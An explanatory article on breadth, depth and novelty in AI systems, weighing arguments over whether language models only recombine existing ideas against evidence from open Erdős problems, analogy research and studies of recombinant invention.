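# Breadth and depth of intelligence in AI systems, and whether broad models can produce new solutions

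## What breadth, depth and novelty mean

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue any text a user gives it. One such model can answer questions in law, chemistry and number theory, translate between languages and write software, which is a wider range than any human expert has. In 2025 and 2026 these models also began to solve open research problems, including dozens left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Researchers disagree about how far this breadth explains such results. Some hold that models only rearrange what people have already written. Others answer that human creativity works the same way. A third view is that the breadth of models complements the depth of human experts. People in this debate do not always mean the same thing by "broad", "deep" or "new".

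### Breadth, depth and their neighbours

Breadth is competence across many fields and problems, at any level of difficulty. A good family doctor has it. Depth is the ability to solve one hard problem by building many steps that depend on one another, and by finding a new idea where the known ones fail, as Andrew Wiles did in his seven years of work on Fermat's Last Theorem.

Dependent steps add a separate difficulty because errors compound. Suppose a solver gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never notices a mistake. It will get a 10-step argument right about 90 percent of the time, but a 500-step argument less than 1 percent of the time. A solver that can find and fix its mistakes does far better, so depth depends as much on self-correction as on skill at each step. Breadth doesn't have this difficulty, because failing one problem doesn't affect the next.

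Breadth of knowledge is different from generality, since an encyclopaedia has broad knowledge but cannot solve problems. *Horizontal vs vertical generality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats this as a difference between inputs and outputs, where knowledge concerns fields of information and generality concerns tasks. Horizontal generality is the ability to contribute to many different tasks, as a calculator or a search engine does. Vertical generality is the ability to complete a task efficiently with little outside help, as an animal does when it feeds itself and raises its young. The discussion under the post suggests measuring both against a long list of tasks. A system's horizontal generality is the number of tasks it can contribute to, and its vertical generality within a task is the fraction of the necessary thinking it can do itself. On a list of three tasks (launch a profitable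 AI system, build a skyscraper, live the life of a cat), a calculator scores two for horizontal generality and a cat scores one.

Vertical generality is different from depth. A program that books a trip from the first search to the final receipt is vertically general for that task, though no part of the task is hard. A mathematician who finds the decisive idea in a proof but needs colleagues to check it and write it up has depth without much vertical generality. The same can be true of an AI system when people choose its problem and judge its answer. Horizontal generality is also not quite the same as breadth, because it requires only a contribution, which a calculator can make to building a skyscraper without being competent at building.

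### How developers make, use and check a language model

Few developers disclose how they train their models, but in *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) at the Institute of Foundation Models released the training data, code and intermediate versions of six models. Most of the computing went into pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right token more likely. The largest K2 model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, and four of the smaller ones on 22 trillion. Roughly 10 trillion of the tokens in these collections were synthetic (machine-generated).

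Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge, but it also makes originality harder to test. If the training data included a published solution to the test problem, or to a close variant, a correct answer may be recall. Researchers use the term contamination when a test's questions or answers are in the training data. Outsiders can search the K2 data for test questions and answers, but they can't search the data behind most leading models.

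The next main stage is reinforcement learning. The K2 Team had copies of its largest model attempt tasks that included searching, using tools and scientific reasoning. A verifier, meaning anything that checks a result automatically, scored each outcome, and the training software adjusted the weights to favour the behaviour that had succeeded. Unlike pretraining, which rewards a likely continuation of a text, reinforcement learning rewards a successful outcome however the model reached it. In *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a system to write mathematical proofs, with a proof checker as the verifier.

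Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Each step becomes part of the text the model continues from, so the model can build on earlier steps or abandon ones that failed. Longer reasoning takes more computation and often gives better answers on hard problems.

Another way to use more computing is to ask a model the same question many times. The model produces a probability for every possible next token and the software draws one at random, so the answer can differ each time. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 1 percent, 250 attempts give a 92 percent chance of at least one success. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tried this on a set of real software faults. Their model repaired 15.9 percent of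 them with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250. The chance of success per attempt must mostly have been below 1 percent for the faults that remained. Repetition also helps only where something can pick out the right answer, as a test suite can for software.

For mathematics, the best such judge is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Once a theorem and its proof are written in Lean, the checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open problems stated in Lean, a problem counts as solved only when the checker accepts a proof. Other benchmarks are less strict. HorizonMath, for instance, accepts a conjectured formula if it matches a known numerical value to high precision, which is strong evidence but not a proof. Strict checking matters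 because AI solutions can be unreliable. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which is about translating research papers into Lean, cites a Google DeepMind project in which only 6.5 percent of 200 graded AI solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct".

However, Lean checks the statement as typed, which may differ from the one intended. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal version omits "greater than 2", it is false because 2 is a counterexample, and a program could refute it in a few lines without addressing Goldbach's question. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a growing collection of open problems in Lean, calls such errors misformalisations and sorts them by origin. The translator may have mistranslated a clear statement, the original may have lacked detail, or the original may have failed to express what its author intended.

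### What counts as creative

Psychologists mostly use what they call the standard definition of creativity, which requires originality and effectiveness together. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, show what "together" involves. If a judge simply adds a score for originality to a score for usefulness, an aeroplane made of cinder blocks earns half marks, and so does a reinvented wheel. They propose multiplying instead:

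C = U^α × O^β, with α + β = 1,

where U is usefulness and O originality, each between 0 and 1, and the exponents set their relative weight. A zero on either side now brings the whole score to zero. Kim and Runco also offer an optional factor for authentic intention and assign purely AI-generated work a zero on it, so that no such work can count as creative, however good it is. That is a decision about the word. It leaves open what AI systems can produce.

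Ye, Gu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* that in mathematics, correctness takes the place of usefulness. A proof checker can settle correctness, but originality is harder to judge, partly because "new" has two meanings. The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) distinguishes them in *Computer Models of Creativity*. An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if it is also new to everyone else. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, but that doesn't make the girl less imaginative.

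Both kinds of newness are hard to establish for a language model. Showing that an answer is new to the model requires knowing its training data, which outsiders usually cannot inspect, and showing that it is new to history requires a literature search, which can always miss something. Ye and colleagues compared answers with a fixed collection of known solutions. They showed each model a competition problem with some of its known solutions and asked for a different one. Some correct answers differed from the solutions shown but matched another that a human competitor had posted. Others matched nothing in the collection, which made them new relative to it, but they may still have appeared in the models' training data.

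### Four levels of novelty

Boden also distinguishes three ways a new idea can come about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas that nobody had put together. Exploratory creativity finds ideas that the rules of an accepted style of thinking, or "conceptual space", already allowed. Transformational creativity changes those rules so that people can have ideas that were previously impossible. Boden compares the last two to driving with a road map. A driver can turn onto a small road that was already on the map, but a thinker can also build a new road, which Boden likens to a new technique, or even re-route the motorway.

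This picture gives four levels of novelty in a solution. The lowest is a *new problem*, which means applying a known method to a question that nobody had settled. In the picture, this is an unvisited village at the end of an existing road. In 1705 Edmond Halley applied Isaac Newton's published method for computing a comet's orbit to two dozen recorded comets. He found that those of 1531, 1607 and 1682 followed nearly the same path, and concluded that they were a single comet that would return around 1758, as it did.

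A *new combination* joins known methods or ideas for the first time. Boden's example is William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump, which linked two things that were already familiar. According to structure-mapping theory, analogies like this carry over relations between parts rather than surface similarities.

A *new technique* is a method without precedent, the new road on Boden's map. In a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the mathematician Terence Tao recalled that Newton invented whole areas of mathematics to explain his results. Calculus is the famous example, and it shows that novelty is a matter of degree, since Pierre de Fermat and Isaac Barrow had already found ways to draw tangents to many curves.

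A *new concept* changes the questions people can ask. Chemists had pictured organic molecules as open strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich Kekulé proposed in 1865 that benzene is a closed ring. According to Boden, this opened up the whole of aromatic chemistry, which chemists explored for many years.

The levels are not sharply separated. Boden accepts that there is no clear line between exploring a space and transforming it, because even a trivial rule change permits something that was impossible before. Her essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), drew a sharper objection from Alan Bundy, who works on automated reasoning. Bundy pointed out that when the rugby authorities rewrite the rules, they transform the game but also explore a higher space of possible rules. Boden's answer to this kind of objection is that transforming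 a space changes some of its original rules, while exploring it changes none. This preserves the distinction, but a judge still has to decide which rules belonged to the original space, and two careful readers may well put the same proof on neighbouring levels.

The levels rank solutions by their distance from existing methods, not by their worth or difficulty. Boden notes that even Mozart, and Crick and Watson, spent most of their time exploring. In 2009 she also thought that combination, the easiest kind of creativity for people, was the hardest for computers, partly because no program had anything like an adult's store of concepts and associations. Pretraining has since given models a very large store. She thought the other half of the difficulty was telling the few interesting combinations from the many dull ones.

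### Unsolved problems and published tools

A report that an AI system has found something "novel" can therefore refer to the problem or to the method. Even showing that a problem had not been solved before takes work. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) includes the history of what was, by its account, the first recognised Erdős problem solved autonomously by an AI system with no earlier solution found. The problem's statement on the website that collects Erdős problems was vague, and an early version of the proof settled one reading of it, possibly not the one Erdős intended. After the system had fully resolved the problem, a contributor with a record of finding forgotten precedents for supposedly new AI results searched the literature and found no earlier solution, though such a search cannot prove that none exists.

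Solving an open problem does not always require a new technique. A problem may stay open because no known technique solves it, or because hardly anyone has tried. Tao told Patel that AI had by then helped to solve about fifty of some 1,100 Erdős problems, and that almost all of the fifty had essentially no literature. The solution typically combined an obscure technique with another published result, so the combination was new but the technique was not. In papers in the leading journals, Tao said, existing methods usually cover perhaps 80 percent of the problem, and mathematicians have to invent something for the rest.

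The two senses of "novel" are easy to confuse because in human mathematics they usually occurred together. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) lists solving open problems and developing new theories and techniques as separate goals, but notes that progress on one has historically brought progress on the other. Mathematicians could therefore use the first as a proxy for the second. Tao expects this link to weaken if people push AI systems hard only towards solving problems. The number of solved problems would then no longer indicate how many new techniques came with them, and somebody would have to read the proofs to find out.

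## The case that models only recombine what is already written

Some researchers accept that language models are useful but expect them to fail wherever a problem needs something new. Their argument has four steps.

1. A model learns patterns from text that already exists.
2. Its answers are compositions of those patterns.
3. Some problems need a part that no text contains, and that nobody could compose from the parts that texts do contain.
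4. A model will therefore fail on those problems.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but whether they are true depends on what counts as a part. If the parts are whole solutions, step 2 is false, because models write working programs that nobody had written before. If the parts are single symbols, step 3 is false, at least for mathematics, because every proof is a finite string of symbols that all appear in the training data. The argument is interesting only if the parts are somewhere between these sizes, and its supporters choose different sizes.

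The argument has three versions. In the "no novelty at all" version, everything a model produces was already in its training data in some form. In the "no new techniques" version, models can apply and combine known methods, even on unsolved problems, but can't invent a method. The "no new concepts" version is limited to the claim that models can't introduce a new kind of object or idea, such as Kekulé's benzene ring.

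### What the argument predicts

One way to test the argument is to compare a model's success rates on two sets of equally hard problems, with the same tools and number of attempts. One set contains problems for which a solution, or a solution to a close variant, was published before the model's training data ended, and the other contains problems with no such published solution. If the model can only return what others have written, its success rate on the second set should be close to zero. A larger model trained on the same texts should do no better, since it has no additional text to draw on. Similar success rates on the two sets would refute this version of the argument.

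The weaker versions predict that, among problems without a write-up, models will fail only on those that need a new technique or concept. A success rate cannot test this prediction, because a model might have solved every problem with known methods, so someone has to read the solutions to see which methods it used.

A test that compares how models do on solved and unsolved problems must use equally hard problems, because unsolved problems are, on average, harder for people too. Models would do worse on open problems than on textbook exercises even if the argument were false. Researchers could instead use problems that people solved soon after the training data ended, since the human solutions give some idea of the difficulty.

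A few successes among very many attempts would also be weaker evidence than they seem. In a LessWrong discussion of whether models have insights, one participant pointed out that a random-word generator would eventually produce an insight too, and wanted to know whether models could produce and recognise insights at least as often as human scientists do.

Originality is also easier to test in some fields than in others. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) points out that contamination may explain high scores on standard exams, and that the originality of prize-winning AI art is too subjective to convince most people. Open problems in mathematics largely avoid both difficulties, because they have no published answer to memorise and a proof is either correct or not.

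### No novelty at all

The most sweeping version of this case is sometimes a definition. *Novel ideas and LLMs*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, starts from the axiom that language models cannot provide novel ideas, and concludes that any idea a model can produce is not novel. This is a reasonable way to filter one's own ideas, since an idea that a model readily suggests has probably occurred to other people. But it is not a finding about models, because no output could contradict it. The post acknowledges that this resembles the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which a speaker protects a generalisation by redefining its terms to exclude each counterexample.

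Simple arithmetic disproves "no novelty at all" as a factual claim. There are about 8 × 10^23 ways to choose two twelve-digit numbers to multiply, which is more than ten billion times the number of tokens in the training data of the largest K2 model. Almost none of these products can have appeared in any text. A model that works one out correctly has stated a truth that nobody had written down. Masley's *AI can obviously create new knowledge* makes a similar point about less trivial cases, arguing that a model that can handle most existing human concepts can use them to connect very different pieces of information, and that some of the connections will be new knowledge. By August 2026, language models had made novel discoveries across many domains, according to METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026).

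Sceptics often expect models to fail "outside the training distribution", meaning on material unlike what the model learned from. The multiplication example also shows that this phrase is ambiguous. The product of two random twelve-digit numbers is outside the range of texts the model learned from, although the method for finding it is within the range of methods. Most problems can be described in several ways, and may be familiar under one description and new under another.

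There may not be a sharp boundary under any one description either. Martha Lewis of the University of Amsterdam compared people and models on tests of analogy, and IEEE Spectrum reported that both did well on the standard versions, but the models' scores fell steeply compared with people's on new variants. Lewis attributed the models' success on the standard versions to shallow pattern matching on similar problems in their training data. This is good evidence that those models, which are now old, depended on familiarity, but it doesn't show that there is a point beyond which problems are completely unfamiliar.

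Further training can also change which problems are inside the distribution. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* tested models from early 2025 on simple tasks such as a sliding puzzle, and took their mistakes as a sign that the architecture might not be capable of novel reasoning. Yet its author was certain that the same models would have no difficulty after training on such tasks. A sceptic therefore has to say which problems are outside the distribution before anyone knows which ones the model solves, or the claim can't be tested.

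### No new techniques

In early 2025 Cole Wyeth, who works on mathematical models of ideal learning agents, claimed on LessWrong that language models had never produced an original insight. Wyeth granted that they could solve unseen problems by standard methods, and did not count new but trivial statements, such as the value of an expression nobody had calculated before. Wyeth's is therefore a "no new techniques" view. Nikita Zhivotovskiy, a statistician at Berkeley, expressed a milder form of it in January 2026, in an interview that Slashdot relayed from MIT Technology Review. Zhivotovskiy said that models so far seemed mainly to combine existing results, sometimes incorrectly, rather than produce new approaches.

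The AI safety researcher Abram Demski responded to Wyeth by asking the forum for counterexamples, which had to be insights that helped a scientific or mathematical project and were not available anywhere else. Demski thought it plausible that some existed. To predict text well, a model has to build a picture of the world from scattered information, and that picture may contain facts that no text states. If so, step 2 of the argument understates what a model can learn from its training data.

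Demski cited a 2024 experiment as partial evidence. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 further on documents about a city with a code name such as "City 50337". The documents gave only its distances to named cities. Distances to three known places are generally enough to locate a city, but none of the documents identified it. Afterwards a model could answer that the city was Paris, and could answer questions about it, such as which foods are common there, without writing out any reasoning. In a similar test, a model that had been shown only the results of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, especially in the smaller model and for complicated patterns.

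So a model can learn a fact that none of its training documents states. But Demski admitted that the set-up was artificial, because the experimenters already knew the answer. The model also had a rich concept of Paris beforehand, and only had to work out that the code name referred to it.

Later work supports this narrower reading. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risky choices that never used words like "risk", and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined what causes such effects inside models. In many cases, the extra training had done little more than add one constant vector to the model's internal activity, which pushed all of its output towards a general concept. The models had apparently matched the scattered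 evidence to a concept they already had, which scientists often do too, but which is different from inventing a technique.

The examples that other readers sent Demski were hard to judge for a different reason. An immunologist had asked OpenAI's model o1-pro how to study T cells, immune cells that become exhausted when they fight a tumour, and the prompt told the model to draw inspiration from Battle Royale video games. The immunologist was especially impressed by its proposal to expose the cells to escalating challenges at well-chosen intervals. The model worked out the details of the analogy, but the idea of drawing on this distant field came from the immunologist.

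Months later Wyeth still considered the examples weak. One participant in the discussion found it suspicious that the excitement came from fields like biology, where ideas are hard to check, and asked why there was no comparable progress on open problems in mathematics. Mathematical results came later. Late in 2025 Wyeth wrote that the original position "already does not seem to hold up very well". Wyeth had underestimated how much models that write out their reasoning would improve, and had doubted that reinforcement learning would work so well on them, but had still seen no very convincing original insight. When OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 had solved an open problem in learning theory without assistance, Wyeth thought it might be the first result to meet that standard.

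### Too wide and too shallow

Wyeth's claim was mainly about what models had done so far. Taylor Gordon Lunt, a programmer, tried to explain why they would be unable to do more. Lunt distinguishes shallow thinking, which covers recall and step-by-step logic of any length, from deep thinking, which finds the new "critical insights" that make a hard problem manageable. Shallow thinking is enough to use an insight once someone has found it. An insight here is a pattern or rule of thumb for narrowing a search, so Lunt's view is also a version of "no new techniques".

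In *My AI predictions for 2027* (2025), Lunt argues that the shape of a language model's network leaves it without many of the links between distant subjects that a new idea would need. The network is a stack of layers, each of which does a small amount of computing on the output of the layer below. GPT-3 had 96 layers, with up to 49,152 artificial neurons in a layer. According to Lunt, a network this wide has room to memorise the same principle separately for each subject, such as the difference between correlation and causation in psychology and again in software testing. A brain can't store everything it encounters, so it has to compress it into general principles.

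A model has few layers, which limits how many steps that each depend on the last it can take before it produces a token. Lunt's example is the Collatz rule, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. Starting from 27, the rule takes 111 steps to reach 1. A model with 96 layers that computed one step per layer could not count those steps before answering, so it would need to have memorized the answer.

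One reader replied that the human brain is much wider than GPT-3 and possibly shallower. People react consciously in about 200 milliseconds, and a neuron needs about one millisecond to influence its neighbours, so a conscious reaction can involve a chain of at most 200 neurons. If people have deep thoughts, they must get the extra steps by thinking for longer. A network's proportions seem to matter. *Combinatorial Creativity* (2025) trained many small models to find new paths through a large graph of concepts, and found a best depth and width for a given amount of computing. But developers can adjust width, so this result isn't evidence of a barrier to new solutions.

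Models can also get extra steps by thinking for longer, as a reply in the thread *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking* points out. Each token a model writes becomes input for the next pass through all of its layers, so a thousand tokens of reasoning allow up to 96,000 layers of computing in sequence. In the standard design, each layer working on a new token can also read what the layer below computed for every earlier token. Lunt therefore overstates the handicap by comparing this process to a person who may write down one word every ten seconds and then forgets everything about the problem except the words so far. The real restriction is that results from a high layer can return to a low one only through a written token, which holds much less information.

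Lunt conceded in the same thread that almost any architecture would be sufficient at a large enough scale. The remaining argument is about how much computing is needed, and Lunt's follow-up, *Shallow vs Deep Thinking*, develops it using board games. There are at least 10^120 possible games of chess, far too many to search, and players manage only because they have learned which moves to ignore. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, discovered such patterns in Go by playing millions of games against itself. By Lunt's estimate, that training took 10 to 100 billion times as much computing as the finished program uses to play a single game. Lunt credits the training process with the insights, because the finished network only applies them. A system that could have new insights on demand would have to do something like this training for every hard problem. Lunt guessed very roughly that this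 would need a million times the computing behind GPT-4.5, which would take about 17 years to reach if computing grew 2.25 times a year.

This argument is better than the one about width, but developers can combine the two processes more flexibly than it implies. They already train language models by reinforcement learning, the general method used to train AlphaGo Zero. Hubert and colleagues went further with a proof-writing system that, for the hardest competition problems, generated millions of variants of each problem and trained on them before answering. This is close to what Lunt thought necessary, and although it was expensive, it did not take 17 years. However, the system worked in Lean, which gave it fast feedback on every attempt. Lunt is right that nothing comparable exists for the human body or the economy.

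Lunt also proposed a test of deep thinking. The problem must not have an easy step-by-step solution, and the model must not have memorised the answer or any insight that would make it much easier. An ordinary list of questions can't guarantee this, since someone may have posted a solution to a similar problem on a Turkish website twenty years ago. Lunt suggested generating games at random instead. Each game would have 2^*n* positions, two possible moves at each turn and a small set of random rules, and the model would have to decide whether the first player could force a win within a given number of steps.

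Lunt at first thought it so obvious that models would fail that the experiment was not worth running. Lunt later ran a related experiment with board games and found that models differed less from one another on complex games than on simple ones. Lunt's theory predicts this result if newer models have improved only at shallow thinking. But the same result would appear if the complex games were too hard for any 2025 model, whatever kind of thinking was improving.

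### No new concepts

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen defended the most cautious version of the argument in *Views on when AGI comes* (2023) and in the long discussions that followed. Benson-Tilsen expected AI to make many gains in fields already set up for mechanical manipulation, but did not regard such gains as a sign of general intelligence. New proofs vary widely in difficulty, and success with the easiest is little evidence of an ability to produce the hardest. Benson-Tilsen would be much more impressed if mathematicians began to take concepts from models' reasoning and build further theory on them.

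This is difficult to test experimentally. Benson-Tilsen imagined removing all mention of angular momentum from a model's training data to see whether the model would reinvent it, but later called the example underspecified. Physicists had worked with angular momentum in detail well before anyone explicitly developed the cross product, which textbooks now use to define it. An experimenter would have to decide whether to remove the cross product too, along with every later idea that depends on angular momentum. Most concepts are similarly spread across intellectual history, so how much a model would have to invent depends on how much related material the experimenter removes.

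Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that models lack abduction, which is inferring a new hypothesis to explain something. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, accepts that models have mastered induction, which finds patterns in data, and are quickly mastering deduction, which derives consequences from premises. The main example is general relativity, because Einstein had little relevant data to find patterns in and could not deduce the theory's starting principles from earlier physics.

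*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, sorts most of a recent run of AI results in mathematics into two groups. Some were counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove, and others applied existing techniques that the experts on the problem didn't know or hadn't thought of using. The essay calls both creative but finds no case of an AI system developing a substantial new conceptual framework. It makes no claim about what is possible in principle, and its two authors expect models to gain this ability "sooner rather than later".

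In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) argues that current AI discovery systems are limited in principle. The examples are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems in which a language model writes programs, an automatic judge scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. The problem statement fixes the type of thing the system looks for, such as a large set with a certain property. More computing power makes the search for that type more thorough but never adds another type. Gangloff calls this "a difference in kind, not degree".

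The history of algebra shows the kind of new concept such a system would miss. By 1824 Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. Some of these equations can still be solved with arithmetic and roots, but no list of examples could explain which ones. Évariste Galois associated each equation with a group, the collection of allowed ways to rearrange its solutions, and showed that a property of the group determines whether the equation can be solved this way. Nobody searching for better formulas would have come across groups, because a group is not a formula. Alan Turing similarly defined computation by first seeing that mathematics could describe a clerk following a rulebook, rather than by choosing the best of several known definitions.

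Gangloff acknowledges that the argument's weak point is its premise that current models only recombine a learned stock of moves. This premise is inferred from the models' record and is not an established fact about how they work. Gangloff calls the claim a bet that will be lost once a system proposes a new category of object that later proves valuable.

Whether something counts as a new "type" also depends on the space being searched. The definition of a group takes a few lines in Lean, so a program that searched all short Lean definitions would have groups among its candidates, and relative to that search they would not be a new type. Bundy objected to Boden in the same way, arguing that what transforms one space only explores a larger one. Gangloff answers that a system still needs something to tell it which space to search. That is a serious obstacle, since the space of all definitions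 is enormous and almost everything in it is useless. But overcoming it takes search and judgment, at which systems can improve by degrees, and Gangloff's argument does not show that no amount of improvement would be enough.

It would also be hard to tell when Gangloff has lost the bet. Gangloff suggests that a real concept is short and opens up results that nobody could prove before, whereas a counterexample is typically long and specific to its problem, but says that people can apply this test only in retrospect. Galois's main paper on equations did not appear in print until 1846, 14 years after his death. If an AI system introduced a comparable idea in 2026, mathematicians might not recognise it for years, so the lack of a recognised example so far is only weak evidence that models cannot produce one.

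Even if models produce no new concepts, this may limit them less than it seems. A reply to Benson-Tilsen's post argues that powerful new concepts are rare and spread slowly, and that using existing ones skilfully might be enough to take AI well beyond human ability.

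## The case that human creativity is also recombination

Many psychologists think people make discoveries by recombining ideas they already have, mostly by analogy. If they are right, the complaint that AI models only recombine applies to people too.

Like the original argument, this reply depends on what counts as a part. Its supporters also have to explain how people find the few valuable combinations.

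### Combination and choice

In 1908 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré described how he had made some of his discoveries. On a clifftop walk, for example, he realised that certain transformations in arithmetic were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry, which drops Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. He already knew both subjects well but had not seen the connection.

Poincaré, whom writers often cite for the view that creation is combination, agreed that the parts are old but located creativity in choosing among the combinations. In the passage that Bayesian Spectacles' *Henri Poincaré* reprints, he wrote that anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical objects, but that almost all of them are without interest. He wrote, "Invention is discernment, choice." He thought that much of this choosing was unconscious, and in lines quoted by The Marginalian (2012), he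 compared the inventor to an examiner who sees only the candidates who have passed an earlier examination.

Arthur Koestler's *The Act of Creation* (1964) focused on where the combined parts come from. Koestler coined the word "bisociation" for seeing one situation in two normally unrelated frames of reference. Johannes Gutenberg, for example, knew that a seal or a coin punch could stamp a shape, but he needed a way to press a whole page evenly, which he found in the wine press.

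The psychologist Sarnoff Mednick made the idea measurable in 1962. He defined creative thinking as forming associated elements into new and useful combinations, and held that the more remote the elements were from one another, the more creative the thinking. People with a "steep" hierarchy of associations respond to "table" with "chair" and soon run out of responses. People with a "flat" hierarchy have a weaker first response but go on to reach less obvious words. Mednick's test asks for a word that goes with three others, such as "rat", "blue" and "cottage" (the answer is "cheese"). It measures whether someone can reach a remote association when a right answer exists, but scientists usually don't know whether their problem has one.

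### How an analogy carries knowledge across

Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory (1983) explains how people connect two remote ideas by analogy once they have both in mind. An analogy matches a familiar source to a less familiar target and carries over relations, such as one thing causing another, but not attributes, such as being wet. According to Gentner, people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, because a match in one part of the system suggests what to look for in the rest.

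The wave theory of sound is a good example. The psychologist Holyoak (2025), in *Have humans lost their analogical edge?*, calls it the earliest scientific theory still accepted today and credits it to the Roman engineer Vitruvius, who used it to design theatres. In its modern form, the analogy between water waves and sound matches up as follows.

| Water waves | Sound | Shared relation |
|---|---|---|
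| A stone hits a pond | A voice disturbs the air | A disturbance starts a wave |
| Rings spread from the stone | Sound spreads from the speaker | The wave travels away from its source |
| Ripples rebound from a wall | A cliff returns an echo | A barrier reflects the wave |
| A floating leaf bobs but stays roughly where it is | Air vibrates but doesn't blow towards the listener | The wave travels and the medium stays |
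| A crest and a trough cancel | Two tones can produce silence at some points | Overlapping waves add together |

Anyone can observe the first three rows for both water and sound. The last two are much less obvious for sound, but someone who had matched the first three could predict them. An analogy can therefore produce knowledge that was in neither of its parts. It can also mislead, so somebody still has to test the hypotheses it suggests. Ripples spread in flat circles, whereas sound also spreads upwards, as Vitruvius noted. Air also vibrates along the direction the sound travels, while the surface of a pond mostly rises and falls.

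In *Surfaces and Essences* (2013), Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander make the broadest claim of this kind when they argue that all use of concepts is analogy. When Galileo saw points of light circling Jupiter in 1610, he understood them by analogy with the Moon, and the name of a single object became the name of a category. If new concepts come from extending old ones, then people don't create concepts from nothing either, which is a reply even to the "no new concepts" version of the sceptical argument. But a child who recognises a second dog is also using an analogy in this sense, so analogy alone doesn't explain why Galileo's was harder.

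### Why breadth should help

People are bad at finding analogies by themselves. In an experiment that Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published in 1980, participants read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army into small groups that converged along different roads. They then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The doctor can use the general's method by aiming several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about 30 percent of participants used the story unprompted, compared with about 75 percent once the experimenters hinted that it might help.

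Surface details also mislead people. Gentner and two colleagues (1993) had people read about a hawk that stops a hunter's attacks by giving him some of her feathers. A story about an eagle and a sportsman later reminded them of the hawk story more often than did one about a small country that stops a neighbour's missile attacks by offering to sell it computers. But the same people judged the story about the countries to be the better match.

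Often, one person doesn't know both halves of an analogy. The economist Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) shows how much this could matter. A stock of *n* ideas contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 ideas give 4,950 pairs (and 161,700 triples). Suppose ten specialists each know ten of these ideas, with no overlap, and never talk to one another. Each can form 45 pairs, for a total of 450. The other 4,500 pairs, or 91 percent, are available only to someone who knows more than one field.

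Weitzman also let successful combinations become new ideas that could be combined in turn. If 1 percent of pairs succeed, the 4,950 pairs yield about 50 new ideas. These create 6,225 further pairs, which yield about 62 more, and the next two rounds yield about 112 and 300. Such growth eventually outpaces any exponential. Weitzman concluded that growth would ultimately be limited by people's capacity to develop possible ideas into something usable, not by the supply of those ideas. As in Poincaré's account, this makes selection the scarce resource, and a broader system has more combinations to select from.

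Patent records fit this picture. Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, studied American patents from 1790 to 2010, using the codes that the patent office assigns to each invention's technologies. About 77 percent of the patents had at least two codes. Throughout the period, roughly 60 percent of patents introduced a new combination of codes, while the appearance of new codes slowed greatly. Inventors have apparently relied more on combining existing technologies than on creating new ones. However, examiners must describe every invention with some set of codes, so even a radical invention will look like a combination in these data.

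In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) studied which combinations succeed. Across 17.9 million scientific papers, they compared how often each pair of journals appeared together in reference lists with how often it would by chance. Among papers that cited mostly conventional pairs plus a few very unusual ones, about 9 percent reached the top 5 percent by citations. The rate was between 5 and 6 percent for papers that were only conventional or only unusual, and about 2 percent for papers that were neither. Citations measure influence rather than originality, and a shared reference list is only a rough sign that someone joined two ideas. Still, the result suggests that breadth helps most when a small amount of it is added to solid knowledge of one field.

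### Where the first parts come from

If every idea is a combination of earlier ideas, the chain must either go back forever or start with something that was not a combination. This regress objection shows that recombination can't account for all human thought.

The usual answer is that the first parts came from perception and from abilities that evolution built into the brain, and very few may be needed. W. Brian Arthur and Wolfgang Polak (2006) wrote a program that began with a single electronic component, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. The program joined components at random and kept the circuits that did something useful, which could then serve as parts of larger ones. It eventually built a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. There are about 10^177,554 possible functions with that many inputs and outputs, far too many for random assembly alone to have found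 this one.

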